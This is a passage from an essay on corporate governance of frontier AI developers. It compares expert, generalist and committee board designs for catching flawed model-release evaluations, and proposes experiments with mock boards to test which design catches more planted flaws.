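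Suppose the board has three experts and four generalists, and each expert has a 60% chance of spotting the problem with the limit. If the experts think independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. If they all learned their methods in the same laboratory, that chance could be little better than 60%. The experts may also spend the whole hour on the limit while the generalists listen, so the contract and the old threshold never come up.

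Suppose a board has seven literate directors and no expert. The directors find all three problems: one asks whether the model ran out of room to reason, another remembers the old threshold, and a third mentions the contract. The head of research replies that staff doubled the limit on a sample of tasks and the score rose by only one point. A specialist might have asked for the exact instructions and discovered that staff had also told the model to keep its reasoning short, so it never used the extra room. The directors could hire somebody to check, but only if they suspected that the answer was wrong, and it sounds like a good answer.

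### A specialist committee and a literate board

US rules for audit committees already combine the two approaches, since they encourage including a financial expert and expect every member to have basic financial literacy. A developer could go further by putting at least two technical directors from different backgrounds on its safety committee, along with one or two generalists, and by ensuring that the full board can follow their arguments.

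In the hypothetical release, the second specialist might question a limit that the first takes for granted, and would support any objection the first raised. The generalists could bring up the contract and the old threshold. The full board would then hear the dispute from people who understood it and didn't work for the chief executive.

The main risk is that directors will defer to the committee instead of to one expert. Delaware law lets them rely on the committee's report, but a bare assurance that the committee is satisfied gives them no more information than the same assurance from one expert. The committee should send the board its reasons and any dissent, and the full board should vote on releases that would be hard to reverse. Coffeng and colleagues suggest asking every member what they know, and the chair could do this before anyone gives an opinion.

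Setting up a committee doesn't necessarily make the other directors lose interest in its subject. One director told MIT's researchers that the full board had spent about 20% of its time on technology strategy before it set up a technology committee, and 40% afterwards. That is one person's estimate, and the discussions were about growth rather than danger.

The compromise also requires the company to find two specialists without serious conflicts of interest, and the other directors to study. The specialists need real authority too, whereas the two on OpenAI's safety committee have no vote on the company's own board. Even so, the combination looks better than any of the three boards in the example, because people with different kinds of knowledge would have a chance to catch a bad answer. A board with no outside expert, such as Anthropic's, needn't wait until it can do all of this before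 appointing one. Its first technical director would probably add more than its third, and MIT's finding that one or two make no difference was about profits, not safety.

### Evidence that would decide between the designs

There are too few frontier developers to compare their boards statistically, so an experiment would have to use directors from elsewhere. Researchers could randomly assign people to mock boards with different designs and give every board the same release papers, some with planted flaws. They could then count the flaws each board caught and the sound releases it blocked. They would need about 100 boards of each design to distinguish one whose boards catch 60% of flaws from one whose boards catch 40%. With seven people on each board, comparing four designs would take 2,800 participants, about 20 times as many as Coffeng and colleagues had.

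If literate boards with an outside adviser on call caught as many flaws as boards with expert directors, developers could stop competing for scarce technical directors. If boards with one expert caught only the flaws that the expert noticed, they would need to train the other directors further or add a second expert.

A single company could learn something much sooner by having the other directors write down whether they would approve a release, and why, before and after the technical director speaks. In a practice session, the technical director could deliberately make a bad argument. If the others changed their minds as readily as they did for a good one, they would be deferring to the expert rather than judging the argument. The board could also record who first raised each problem that later proved real. If it was nearly always the technical director, the other directors would need to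 learn more. If outside evaluators kept finding problems that no director had raised, the board would need more expertise.
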